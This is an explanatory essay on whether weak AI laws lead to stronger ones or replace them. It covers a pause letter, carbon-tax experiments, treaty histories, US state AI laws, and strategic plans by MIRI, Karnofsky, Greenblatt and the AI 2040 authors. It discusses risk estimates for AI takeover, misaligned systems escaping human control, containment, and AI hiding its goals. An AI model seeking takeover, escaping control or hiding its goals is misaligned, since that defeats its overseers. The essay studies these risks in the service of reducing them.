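Few governments are ready for a treaty that would keep AI at its present level, and most of the laws that legislators can pass are much weaker. People with the incremental view hope that a weak law will help bring about a stronger one, while people with the all-or-nothing view often fear that it will take the stronger one's place.

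### What each claim predicts

The stepping-stone claim is that a weak measure builds what a stronger one will need, such as an agency with trained staff, evidence about what companies are doing, and allies who want the rules to continue. The substitution claim is that a weak measure uses up politicians' attention and lets the public believe that somebody has dealt with the problem. In the two-rate model, the dispute is about whether a weak measure raises or lowers s, the rate at which lasting safety arrives.

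A weak law's effect on the chance of a stronger one can easily be larger than its direct effect. Suppose that a weak law lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and that a strong law would lower it by a further 20. The weak law then does more harm than good if it reduces the chance of the strong one by more than five points, say from 30% to 24%. If it instead raises that chance from 30% to 36%, more than half of its value comes from making the strong law more likely.

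If the stepping-stone claim is right, places with weak laws should get strong ones sooner than similar places without them, whereas if the substitution claim is right, support for a strong law should fall once a weak one is on offer. A single case can't show which claim is right, because a strong law that followed a weak one might have come sooner without it, and where no strong law followed, there may never have been any chance of one. Experiments allow a proper comparison, but their participants make only hypothetical decisions.

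### The argument over a six-month pause

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he explained that the pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its abilities at the time, he wrote, and making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, which is about 60 times the six-month minimum the letter proposed.

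Yudkowsky objected mostly to the letter's description of the problem, which he thought was wrong and did not want to put his name to. He thought the pause itself would be an improvement, so he was not applying the permanence claim.

Some people who were unsure about the pause still saw value in learning how to arrange one. Mati, in *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments*, thought a six-month pause by only a few labs would probably have done harm, but wanted humanity to get better at coordinating a pause in case it ever needs one.

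In an online discussion of slowing AI, one participant argued that a slowdown would probably do harm if it was not global, ended too early or held back only the most careful companies. Less careful companies could catch up, and unused computing power would allow a sudden jump when the slowdown ended. Someone objected that this sounded like a demand for a perfect strategy or nothing. The participant denied it and was fairly enthusiastic about short-term successes that seemed likely to support a good long-term system, such as worldwide monitoring of computing power and safety tests for large training runs, but worried that most short pauses would not lead to such a system.

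A campaigner for a global moratorium answered a similar doubt by saying that even an unsuccessful campaign could slow the race a little, and that people could use the time gained to gain more. This is possible, but the amount of time gained depends on how likely one pause is to lead to another. If each one-year pause has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the pauses last two years in total on average. If the chance is 90%, they last ten. A pause that companies and voters see as a pointless sacrifice could lower the chance of renewal, and one that produced useful safety research could raise it.

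The same campaigner was asked whether AI was like factory farming, where some activists demand abolition and others work for better conditions. The campaigner thought the comparison failed because the world will not end if factory farming continues for another fifteen years, whereas partial measures on AI have to lead to stronger ones soon.

Another contributor to the debate about a pause proposed starting one only when a model fails certain safety tests. The contributor argued that more people would support this rule because it would not yet require companies to stop anything they were doing, and that evidence from more capable models would later make people willing to pause for longer. A critic replied that governments need years to negotiate a treaty, so if they wait for that evidence before negotiating, they may finish too late.

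### Experiments on a carbon tax

Climate researchers have tested the substitution claim directly. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on whether offering people a mild energy policy lowers their support for a carbon tax of $40 per ton. The mild policy was a "nudge" that would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

In the first experiment, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them adopted it. The others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% of them adopted the tax.

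| Participants and policies | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people online | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people online, with the tax's costs emphasised | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people online, costs emphasised | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people online, costs emphasised, with a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
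| 409 people online, asked about one policy and then the other | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school, asked about one and then the other | 76% | 59% |

The eight-point drops in the second and third rows could be due to chance, but the combined results of the climate experiments show a clear effect. Offering the pension nudge did not change support for the carbon tax, so people were not just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. It did lower support for higher social security contributions, a policy in its own field. The effect also appeared among the policy school's graduates, more than half of whom had worked on public policy.

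In the last experiment, two messages removed the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. But when people who considered the nudge first also learned that it would cut emissions only slightly, support for the tax was 72%, and when they learned that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes, it was 73%. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge, so people could hear that a mild policy was too small to solve the problem and still want it.

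This matters for AI laws because their supporters can choose how to describe them. A governor could say that a new law would reduce the danger only slightly, which is the kind of information that removed the effect in the experiment, or could instead announce that the state had made AI safe.

### Later studies of the effect

Later research does not show that mild policies usually undermine strong ones. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Costly Distractions*, found a related effect in two experiments with 1,800 people in total. Some participants read about policies aimed at individual behaviour, such as awareness campaigns, and others read about taxes and mandates. The first group was more likely to propose policies aimed at individual behaviour and to hold individuals responsible for the problem. They were also more likely to give money to an organisation that educates individuals than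 to one that seeks systemic reform.

Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, tested whether seeing policies aimed at individuals makes people less supportive of systemic ones, and found no such effect in Iran or Australia. In their first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students each rated ten climate policies. Some saw eight that targeted individuals and two that changed the system, some saw the reverse, and some saw five of each. In the second, 624 members of the Australian public either saw only one kind of policy or took a science quiz. Support for strong government policies was about the same whichever list people had seen.

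The two results are compatible. In the 2019 experiments, people decided whether to adopt the mild policy, which may have made them feel they had already done something. In the Iranian and Australian experiments, participants only rated how effective policies were. Less reassuringly, among the Australian public, people who said they came across more individual solutions in daily life supported climate policy slightly less, although this correlation does not show which caused which.

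Whether partial measures reduce support for stronger ones seems to depend on who pays. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy, and did so only when the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals instead of industry. AI disclosure laws and limits on training both put their direct costs on companies, which suggests a smaller effect. A long halt would be different if people came to believe it was depriving them of cures or cheap services.

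The effect of a mild measure also depends on whether people think it is enough. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* describes surveys by Seth Werfel in Japan, in which people who had recently recycled something were only slightly less willing to support a carbon tax, a difference that could have been due to chance. Among those who thought recycling was important, however, support was 15% lower. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, concludes from this literature that the loss of support is often small and avoidable. She advises campaigners to be honest about how little a small step achieves, to choose steps that resemble the policy they eventually want, and to present both as parts of one goal.

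By that standard, a law that makes AI companies submit to inspections is a better first step towards a treaty with inspectors than a campaign asking people to use chatbots responsibly. But all of these studies surveyed the public, so they cannot show whether a legislature that has spent a year on one AI bill will make time for another.

### How countries came to tax carbon

The history of climate policy offers some support for the claim that partial measures lead to stronger ones. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, studied the order in which large economies adopted eight kinds of climate policy, including subsidies, regulations and research programmes. Countries that eventually put a price on carbon tended to do so last, on average 5 to 18 years after the other policies. Those that already had a wider range of policies also tended to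 set a higher price.

The earlier policies could have helped lead to a carbon price by making clean technology cheaper and creating industries that gain from stricter rules. But a government that already planned a carbon price might have adopted subsidies first to make it easier to bear, in which case the plan caused the earlier policies. The sequence also comes only from countries that eventually adopted a carbon price. At the end of 2020, about 150 countries and 85% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions still had no carbon price, and some of those countries had used milder policies for years.

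The delay would be a serious problem for AI. At the 5% yearly hazard rate in the earlier examples, the chance of a catastrophe during the wait is 22% if it lasts 5 years and 59% if it lasts 18.

### A treaty that tightened and a treaty that stalled

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, shows how quickly a partial measure can be strengthened. Its original terms required rich countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. That would have slowed the build-up of ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere without stopping it, so someone with the all-or-nothing view could have rightly called the first version inadequate. But in 1990 the member countries agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.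 They later added other chemicals to the treaty, and scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, agreeing to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Its preamble named an end to all tests as the goal, but the treaty allowed underground tests. Well over half of the more than 1,000 American tests took place after 1963. A 1974 agreement limited the size of underground explosions, but governments did not complete a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has never come into force.

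The partial nuclear test ban seems to have taken the place of a full one. Much of the public pressure for a ban had come from fear of radioactive fallout, which was turning up in milk and in children's teeth. The partial treaty removed most of the fallout, and the protests faded while the arms race went on. American military leaders had also made their support for the treaty conditional on a vigorous programme of underground tests, so getting their support meant committing to testing that a full ban would have prohibited.

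Still, a comprehensive ban may not have been possible in 1963. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or explosions, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. If the choice was between a partial ban and no ban, the partial ban prevented a great deal of contamination and may not have delayed a comprehensive one. The protesters might have turned to other causes anyway, especially the Vietnam War.

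The rules for changing the two treaties help explain what happened. Under the Montreal Protocol, scientists report to the member countries at least every four years. If the members cannot reach consensus, a large majority can speed up the cuts for chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds all members without new ratification. Under the test ban, any of the three original members can block an amendment. In 1991 other countries tried at a conference to turn it into a comprehensive ban, but the United States and Britain opposed the change and it failed.

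The interests also differed. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them, and companies with substitutes to sell could gain from tighter limits. Weapons laboratories had no such substitute for nuclear tests, and each side feared that the other would gain a military advantage. The original problem also stayed visible after the Montreal Protocol. The ozone hole over Antarctica kept growing for years after 1987, so it was hard to think that the first treaty had solved it.

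Advanced AI resembles nuclear testing in ways that make progress harder. Governments see it as a source of military power, and a company that gives up its most capable system has nothing equally profitable to sell instead. As with fallout, people may lose interest while the main danger grows if safety rules stop chatbots from embarrassing their makers but do little about superintelligence. Enforcement looks more promising, because a few companies make the most advanced chips, just as a few made most CFCs.

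### Three state laws

The American state laws on advanced AI seem at first to have grown stronger with each new one, from California's SB 53 to New York's RAISE Act and then Illinois's SB 315. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the three are very similar except that Illinois also requires independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares their provisions.

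| Law | Signed | In force | Independent audits | Rules for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | None | Legal protection |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | None | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Every year from 2028 | Protection, and anonymous reporting with monthly updates |

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law leaves out California's whistleblower protections but gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois went further than both states, and its audits address a complaint about California's SB 53, that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their promises.

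The audits have limits, however. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes them as compliance audits, so the auditor checks whether a company has followed the law, not whether its next model could escape human control. Only developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year need an audit. The fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so for any company that needs an audit, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of the previous year's revenue.

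The sequence also looks less impressive if it starts earlier. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits from 2026 and forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it, and the weaker SB 53 followed. Illinois has restored one part of the vetoed bill, two years later than California would have had it. This shows that a weak law can follow the defeat of a stronger bill, and that the next law may only restore some of what was lost. It is not good evidence that weak laws take the place of stronger ones, since SB 53 did not exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

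None of the three laws gives a state the power to stop a company from building a dangerous system. The laws are becoming stricter about what companies must disclose and prove, but someone who wants a halt can fairly say that the most important power is still missing.

They could still supply evidence for a stronger law. California must publish yearly summaries of the incidents that companies report, and a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions. This is a little like the scientific reviews under the Montreal Protocol, except that the legislature has to pass a new law before a recommendation takes effect. The Illinois audits will take longer to produce evidence because they don't begin until 2028.

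These laws could most directly take the place of stronger ones through Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) already calls the three together essentially a national framework, and lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The Illinois governor, JB Pritzker, has called on Congress and the president to pass something similar. If Congress did so and left the states free to go further, the state laws would have been stepping stones. But President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, describes Illinois and others going ahead regardless. If a federal law copied SB 53 and cancelled everything stricter, the weakest version would become the national limit. This could happen without any change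 in public opinion, which is why Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard.

### The talks between the United States and China

A state law cannot bind a company in Shanghai, so a lasting halt would need at least the United States and China to take part. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

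The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in November 2026 that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. If it holds, it extends a narrower 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

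The talks have thus widened from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general, and the two sides now have a way to talk during an emergency. But neither has accepted a limit on what it may build. The nearest precedent for the incident channel may be the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, two months before the test ban. It made an accidental war less likely and probably helped the two governments trust each other, but it did not slow the arms race. The ozone treaties began almost as modestly. A 1985 convention committed countries to research and cooperation but not to cuts, which came two years later with the Montreal Protocol. A written agreement with a date for review would suggest that the AI talks were leading to stronger measures, as the ozone convention did.

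### Supporting a weak law while asking for more

Advocates of a halt have not generally told people to oppose weaker measures. Yudkowsky called the six-month pause an improvement, though he refused to sign the letter, and the MIRI post on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill welcomed mandatory disclosure because it could prepare the way for an international agreement. Both also said clearly that the measure was not enough. The carbon-tax experiments suggest that this approach is sensible, since similar frankness about the weak policy restored support for the strong one without clearly reducing support for the weak one.

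Loud demands for stronger measures can also backfire. In the online discussion about a moratorium, one person worried that if poorly informed campaigners demanded a complete stop, politicians would dismiss every proposal to slow AI, including the careful ones. Others hoped a radical demand would make moderate proposals look reasonable. Neither side offered evidence about AI, and the effect may depend on how well the campaigners can defend their case.

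Someone who wants a halt has reason to judge a weak law more by whether it helps or blocks stricter rules than by how strict it is. On this view, the Illinois audits deserve support because they would train inspectors and produce evidence, and because the law leaves room for stricter rules. A federal law with the same audits would be much harder to support if it also barred states from adding to them.

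## How each view changes which projects look worthwhile

Someone with $10 million to spend on reducing the danger from AI could pay for alignment research at a leading company, a campaign for a reporting law, public warnings, or work on a treaty to halt superintelligence. People with either view want humanity to survive, but the two groups rank these projects differently, mostly because they disagree about AI and politics.

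An incrementalist would fund the alignment research because it might make the company's next system safer, and because nobody knows how much work a full solution needs. Someone with the all-or-nothing view would reply that the methods will probably fail on a superintelligence and, until then, will help the company sell more powerful products. The disagreement depends mainly on whether methods that work on today's systems will work on much stronger ones. If they do, and are cheap enough for every company to use, even someone who cares only about decisive measures should want them.

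The case for the reporting law depends mainly on whether it would make stronger rules more likely or replace them. Two people who expect the same small direct benefit from the law can disagree about this, and so about whether to support it.

Supporters of both views favour public warnings but may disagree about what the warnings should say. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI. The submission named no specific risk, because its drafters feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign and named the risks in its own submission. An incrementalist could defend the joint text as a way to get a first meeting. Someone who wants a halt would gain little from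 that meeting unless the officials learned what the halt is meant to prevent. The choice between the two approaches depends on whether officials will take useful steps without believing in the larger danger.

The treaty is the natural choice for anyone who thinks only a decisive end to the risk counts. An incrementalist would also welcome it, but would multiply its benefit by how much $10 million could raise its chance of adoption, which may be very little. The money might still do some good if the treaty failed, since inspectors could use the same monitoring equipment to enforce a weaker agreement.

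### Putting a halt first

MIRI spent most of its history on technical alignment research, but in January 2024 it announced that it would put policy first, public communication second and research third. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend work on the most advanced AI. If MIRI is right, hiring another researcher would hardly change the outcome, but a twenty-year delay might give existing researchers time to finish.

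The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets out what MIRI wants governments to do. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitors any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. People could keep using today's AI systems. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, since better training methods would let someone build a dangerous system with fewer chips.

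These terms make sense if a misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone and nobody can tell beforehand how far AI can safely advance. Someone who trusted regulators to recognise dangerous systems before their developers finished training them could accept a ban on only those systems. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but they accept that the political will does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

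MIRI therefore wants governments to build an "off switch" before they agree to use it. By this it means the technical, legal and institutional ability to monitor advanced AI development and stop it if necessary. MIRI argues that the off switch would also help against terrorism and other threats, so governments would have a reason to build it even if they doubted that AI could escape human control. An off switch does not end the danger by itself and may never be used, so MIRI's main strategy includes a partial measure. MIRI values this measure because it makes a decisive one possible.

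MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares the halt with three other futures: a national AI project in the United States, light regulation like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, the halt appeals to MIRI because it depends on the fewest conditions and could succeed in several ways. But a strategy with fewer conditions can still be less likely to work. A strategy that needs one thing with a 10% chance of happening is less likely to succeed than one that needs four independent things with a 70% chance each, which has a 24% chance overall.

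### Karnofsky's playbook

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, prefers to talk about a playbook instead of a plan. Someone who wants to start a company needs a plan, because doing nothing is certain to fail and several things have to go right. A playbook is a set of actions, each of which can help even if people neglect the others.

Suppose survival requires four independent successes, each with a 50% chance. The chance of survival is then about 6%, and work on any one of them is wasted if another fails. Now suppose instead that humanity has a 30% chance of survival without further effort, and that each of four projects has an independent 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. One project raises the chance of survival to 37% even if the other three achieve nothing, and all four together raise it to 54%.

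Karnofsky thinks the real situation is closer to the second case. He sees a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and nobody makes a surprising discovery, though he says this is obviously not good enough. He reasons that the first AIs with roughly human abilities might be easy to align, but they might also be extremely hard to align. If they are easy, careful developers could use them for safety research, for monitoring, and for showing others how dangerous careless development is. A small lead for the careful developers could then grow until safe systems far outnumbered unsafe ones.

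He recommends four kinds of project.

| Project | What a small success could do | What a great success could do |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Reward the first human-level systems more accurately | Produce a cheap method that works far beyond human level |
| Standards and monitoring | Make careless companies look bad to staff and customers | Give governments a tested set of rules to enforce |
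| A careful AI company | Pay for safety research and set an example | Spend a lead of several months on automated safety research |
| Information security | Make stealing a powerful model take months | Contain misaligned systems significantly more capable than people |

Karnofsky considers the last great success far-fetched and thinks the careful company is the riskiest of the four projects. A company can always argue that it has to race today in order to do good later, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether its leaders mean it. He disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. He accepts that companies could get round a voluntary standard, but expects even a weak one to change their behaviour, because breaking it would bring bad publicity and upset employees.

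A pessimist can reject the playbook without making an arithmetic mistake. If the chance of survival without a halt is close to zero, and all four projects would fail against a superintelligence for the same reason, then 30% and 10% are both far too high. Karnofsky doesn't rule this out, but says he hasn't seen what makes many pessimists so confident of it.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

Greenblatt (2025) puts both approaches on one scale in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. He describes five futures, from strong international cooperation to almost no effort, and considers what people could do about misaligned AI in each.

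| Plan | Who acts | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little computing power | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

In Plan D, which Greenblatt thought was roughly today's world, perhaps ten people in each company are trying to put safety measures in place. He estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. By 2026 he had raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19%, and only a nearly ideal version of that plan would now bring the risk down to 7%. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Greenblatt put the risk under Plan C at about 20%.

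Although the risk is lowest under Plan A, Greenblatt concluded that people should mostly work on Plans C and D. These plans need much less political will, and a few employees or one company's leaders could make a difference. He thought the priority in Plan E should be to create more political will.

A draft roadmap by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen covers what a responsible company should do under Plan C. As *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes it, the company should normally keep developing AI until its systems are just capable enough to take over all further safety research. It should then pause and use most of its lead to make those systems trustworthy before handing them the work. The roadmap also recommends using AI to develop ways of verifying an international agreement and to show governments the danger, so that Plan A or B becomes more likely.

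Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows this advice. This warning fits Larsen's estimate of about 70% risk under Plan C better than Greenblatt's 20%. They can agree on what a company should do with a few months' lead and still disagree about whether anyone should be satisfied with that.

### A slowdown that fits neither view neatly

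In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a detailed version of Plan A. Greenblatt and Larsen are two of its six authors. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan as slowing superintelligence so the world is ready when it comes, since people cannot prevent it altogether.

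The agreement begins in 2029. The two countries declare where their AI chips are, inspect each other's data centres, and pause all new training. Training resumes in 2030, at a slower pace and with nearly all AI research open to the public, so that outsiders can spot dangerous methods and other companies can catch up. In 2035 the countries pause again, when their systems match the best human experts. They use vast numbers of these systems for alignment research, under heavy guard, and build superintelligence only when they trust the results.

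People with the all-or-nothing view might object that this plan still leads to superintelligence and, by its own estimate, carries a roughly 20–30% risk of takeover. But it also differs from a typical partial measure because it needs an unprecedented agreement between rivals and could backfire if they abandoned it halfway. Companies would have built many more chips by then. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's director, says in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a renewed race might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before.

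The scenario's solution is to make the new computing power easy to destroy. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each country could destroy the other's new chips, or destroy its own before the other seized them, without attacking either country's homeland.

*Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives three reasons why the slowdown lasts about a decade rather than a century. Arms agreements break down, as New START did when it was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. A country might also be training a dangerous AI on hidden chips, about 1.5% of its total, and the AI Futures Project thinks the country would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage this way. As chips and methods improve, someone could eventually train a dangerous system on equipment too small for inspectors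 to find.

Hamamoto reports estimates by Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, of what would happen if the United States attempted each plan from early 2029. The last column shows how likely five of the authors thought each plan was.

| Plan | Risk of AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
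| B: sabotage of China's AI projects to gain time | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slowdown through US regulation | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: slowdown by the leading company | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland gives Plan A only a 42% chance of leading to a great future because avoiding an AI takeover is not enough. For example, a few people could still use AI to seize power. He is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

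The recommended plan, Plan A, is thus one of the least likely to happen. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. But he also suggests smaller steps in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he says the United States should now regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. These steps include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and making companies use perhaps 80% of their computing power to serve customers, which would leave less for developing new AI. An incrementalist could support all of these steps without believing that Plan A will ever happen.

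### Changing the plan or making it safer

Suppose a donor can either shift five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A or cut the risk within Plan D by a tenth. With Greenblatt's 2025 figures, the shift lowers the overall risk of takeover by

0.05 × (45 − 7) = 1.9 percentage points.

The value of the cut depends on how likely Plan D is. Greenblatt put this at 28% in 2026, so the cut lowers the overall risk by

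0.28 × 0.1 × 45 = 1.3 percentage points.

The shift to Plan A looks better here, but the answer changes with the estimates.

| Estimates used | Gain from the shift to Plan A | Gain from the cut within Plan D |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's 2025 risks, Plan D 28% likely | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Greenblatt's 2026 risks, Plan D 28% likely | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Greenblatt's 2026 risks, Plan D 50% likely | 1.3 points | 2.3 points |
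| Lifland's risks, Plan D 25% likely | 2.4 points | 1.9 points |

These gains are close enough that the choice depends mostly on tractability, or how much the donor can achieve with the money in each case. If Plan A starts with a 5% chance, a five-point shift would double the chance that two rival powers reach an agreement. For the cut, a few safety teams would have to lower the risk in their world from 45% to 40.5%.

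With Greenblatt's 2026 figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A is worth about as much as a 2% cut in Plan D's risk. If $100 million could either shift half a point or pay for a 4% cut, the donor should fund the safety teams, because they would lower the overall risk by 0.5 points, compared with 0.13 for the political campaign. If the same money could either shift three points or pay for only a 2% cut, the campaign would lower the risk about three times as much as the safety teams would.

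Nobody has measured either effect. *The current bottleneck is political will* gives some reasons to think that politics is tractable. Many senior officials have never discussed the loss of control over AI with anyone, so the first serious conversation may take little effort. In Canada, one ControlAI campaigner persuaded a cross-party group of MPs to sign a public statement and set off a series of parliamentary hearings. But the post also cites a study of ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best-tested ways of changing people's minds, which moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. And persuading a few MPs to hold hearings is much easier than persuading the US and Chinese governments to open their data centres to each other.

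A smaller political change, which a single company's leaders could bring about, may be nearly as valuable. If Greenblatt's risk figures of 20% for Plan C and 19% for Plan A are comparable, shifting five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C would lower the overall risk by 1.25 points, almost as much as shifting them to Plan A. Kokotajlo puts the risk at about 90% under Plan D and 70% under Plan C, so by his estimates the same shift would lower the overall risk by one point, while a shift to Plan A would lower it by at least three. Whether a donor should try to persuade one company or two governments therefore depends largely on how much safety work people and AIs can do in a few months.

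Some projects would help under several plans. A better way to detect an AI that is hiding its goals could lower the risk under Plans A, C and D, so counting only its effect under Plan D would undervalue it.

### Full shutdown or controlled slowdown

People who think governments should intervene disagree about whether to stop AI development completely or let it continue under control. Both options first require a difficult agreement among the main countries to put their AI chips where others can inspect them. Supporters of a shutdown argue that it is simpler after that, because inspectors only have to check that nobody trains new systems. Under a controlled slowdown, they argue, regulators would have to keep deciding how much further development is safe while companies press them to allow more.

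*AI 2040* concedes that well-meaning regulators without much expertise would find a shutdown harder to botch, and that a shutdown might even be better than Plan A. It still favors Plan A because it expects a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so. Researchers would have only older systems to study in the meantime, so they would have made less progress on alignment by the time the race resumed.

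This argument depends on how long a shutdown would last. Suppose the risk of takeover is 5% if the shutdown lasts until researchers solve alignment, and 75%, Lifland's estimate for Plan D, if it collapses before then. The shutdown then has a lower risk than Plan A's 28% only if it has more than a 67% chance of lasting. Someone who thinks Plan A has a 50% risk, because alignment is harder than Lifland believes, would prefer the shutdown even if it had only a 36% chance of lasting.

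In an online debate comparing a shutdown of AI development with a controlled slowdown, one participant agreed that a shutdown would be simpler but expected leaders to break it in secret. The participant argued that many leaders are old enough to expect to die without the medical advances that superintelligence might bring, and that some experts would tell them the risk was only about 20%. Others replied that governments willing to cheat on a shutdown would cheat on a controlled slowdown too, and that most people would be horrified by even a 5% risk of destroying the world. The first participant still supports a shutdown in public, but works on alignment in case it never happens.

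MIRI's draft agreement would have countries ban research that brings superintelligence closer, while Plan A would have them publish it. Publication makes dangerous work easier to catch, but one critic fears that somebody would then publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which the limits on large data centres would not prevent.

People inside AI companies are also divided. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop. Those who think it fixable might ask for more safety researchers, while those who want a halt might refuse to work on the next model. Both groups could support outside inspections, which would help show whether the fixes had worked and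 would be needed to enforce a halt.

### One person's project and the community's mix

The best project for one more person can differ from the project that most people should be doing. Suppose that a community of 100 people divides its work between research and advocacy, and that its total value is

2√R + √A,

where R is the number of researchers and A is the number of advocates. Research is more valuable for any given number of people, but each extra person adds less than the one before. The best mix is 80 researchers and 20 advocates. If the community already has 95 researchers and only 5 advocates, however, one more advocate adds about twice as much as one more researcher. A newcomer should then choose advocacy, even though most of the community should be doing research.

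People's abilities matter too. If the newcomer would be a good researcher but only a third as effective at advocacy as an ordinary advocate, research is the better choice after all. Karnofsky likewise thinks most people should choose among his four kinds of project mainly by personal fit.

*The current bottleneck is political will* applies this kind of reasoning to AI governance in the United States, which had about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in 2025. Its author would prefer equal numbers, or perhaps three advocates for every researcher. This is a rough judgement, and the author does advocacy and admits to having a stake in the question. The current ratio doesn't by itself show that the mix is wrong, since research may need more people than advocacy does. But a donor who agrees with the author should fund advocates until the mix improves, whatever ratio would be ideal for a mature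 field.

Advocacy may also become more effective as more people do it, at least at first. The same post argues that officials rarely change their priorities after one conversation, and take an issue more seriously when several people raise it independently. One advocate might achieve almost nothing, while five might achieve a lot. A donor who judged each advocate separately would turn down all five, so it would make more sense to fund them as a group. The post argues that funders should stop rejecting governance projects just because someone else is already doing similar work.

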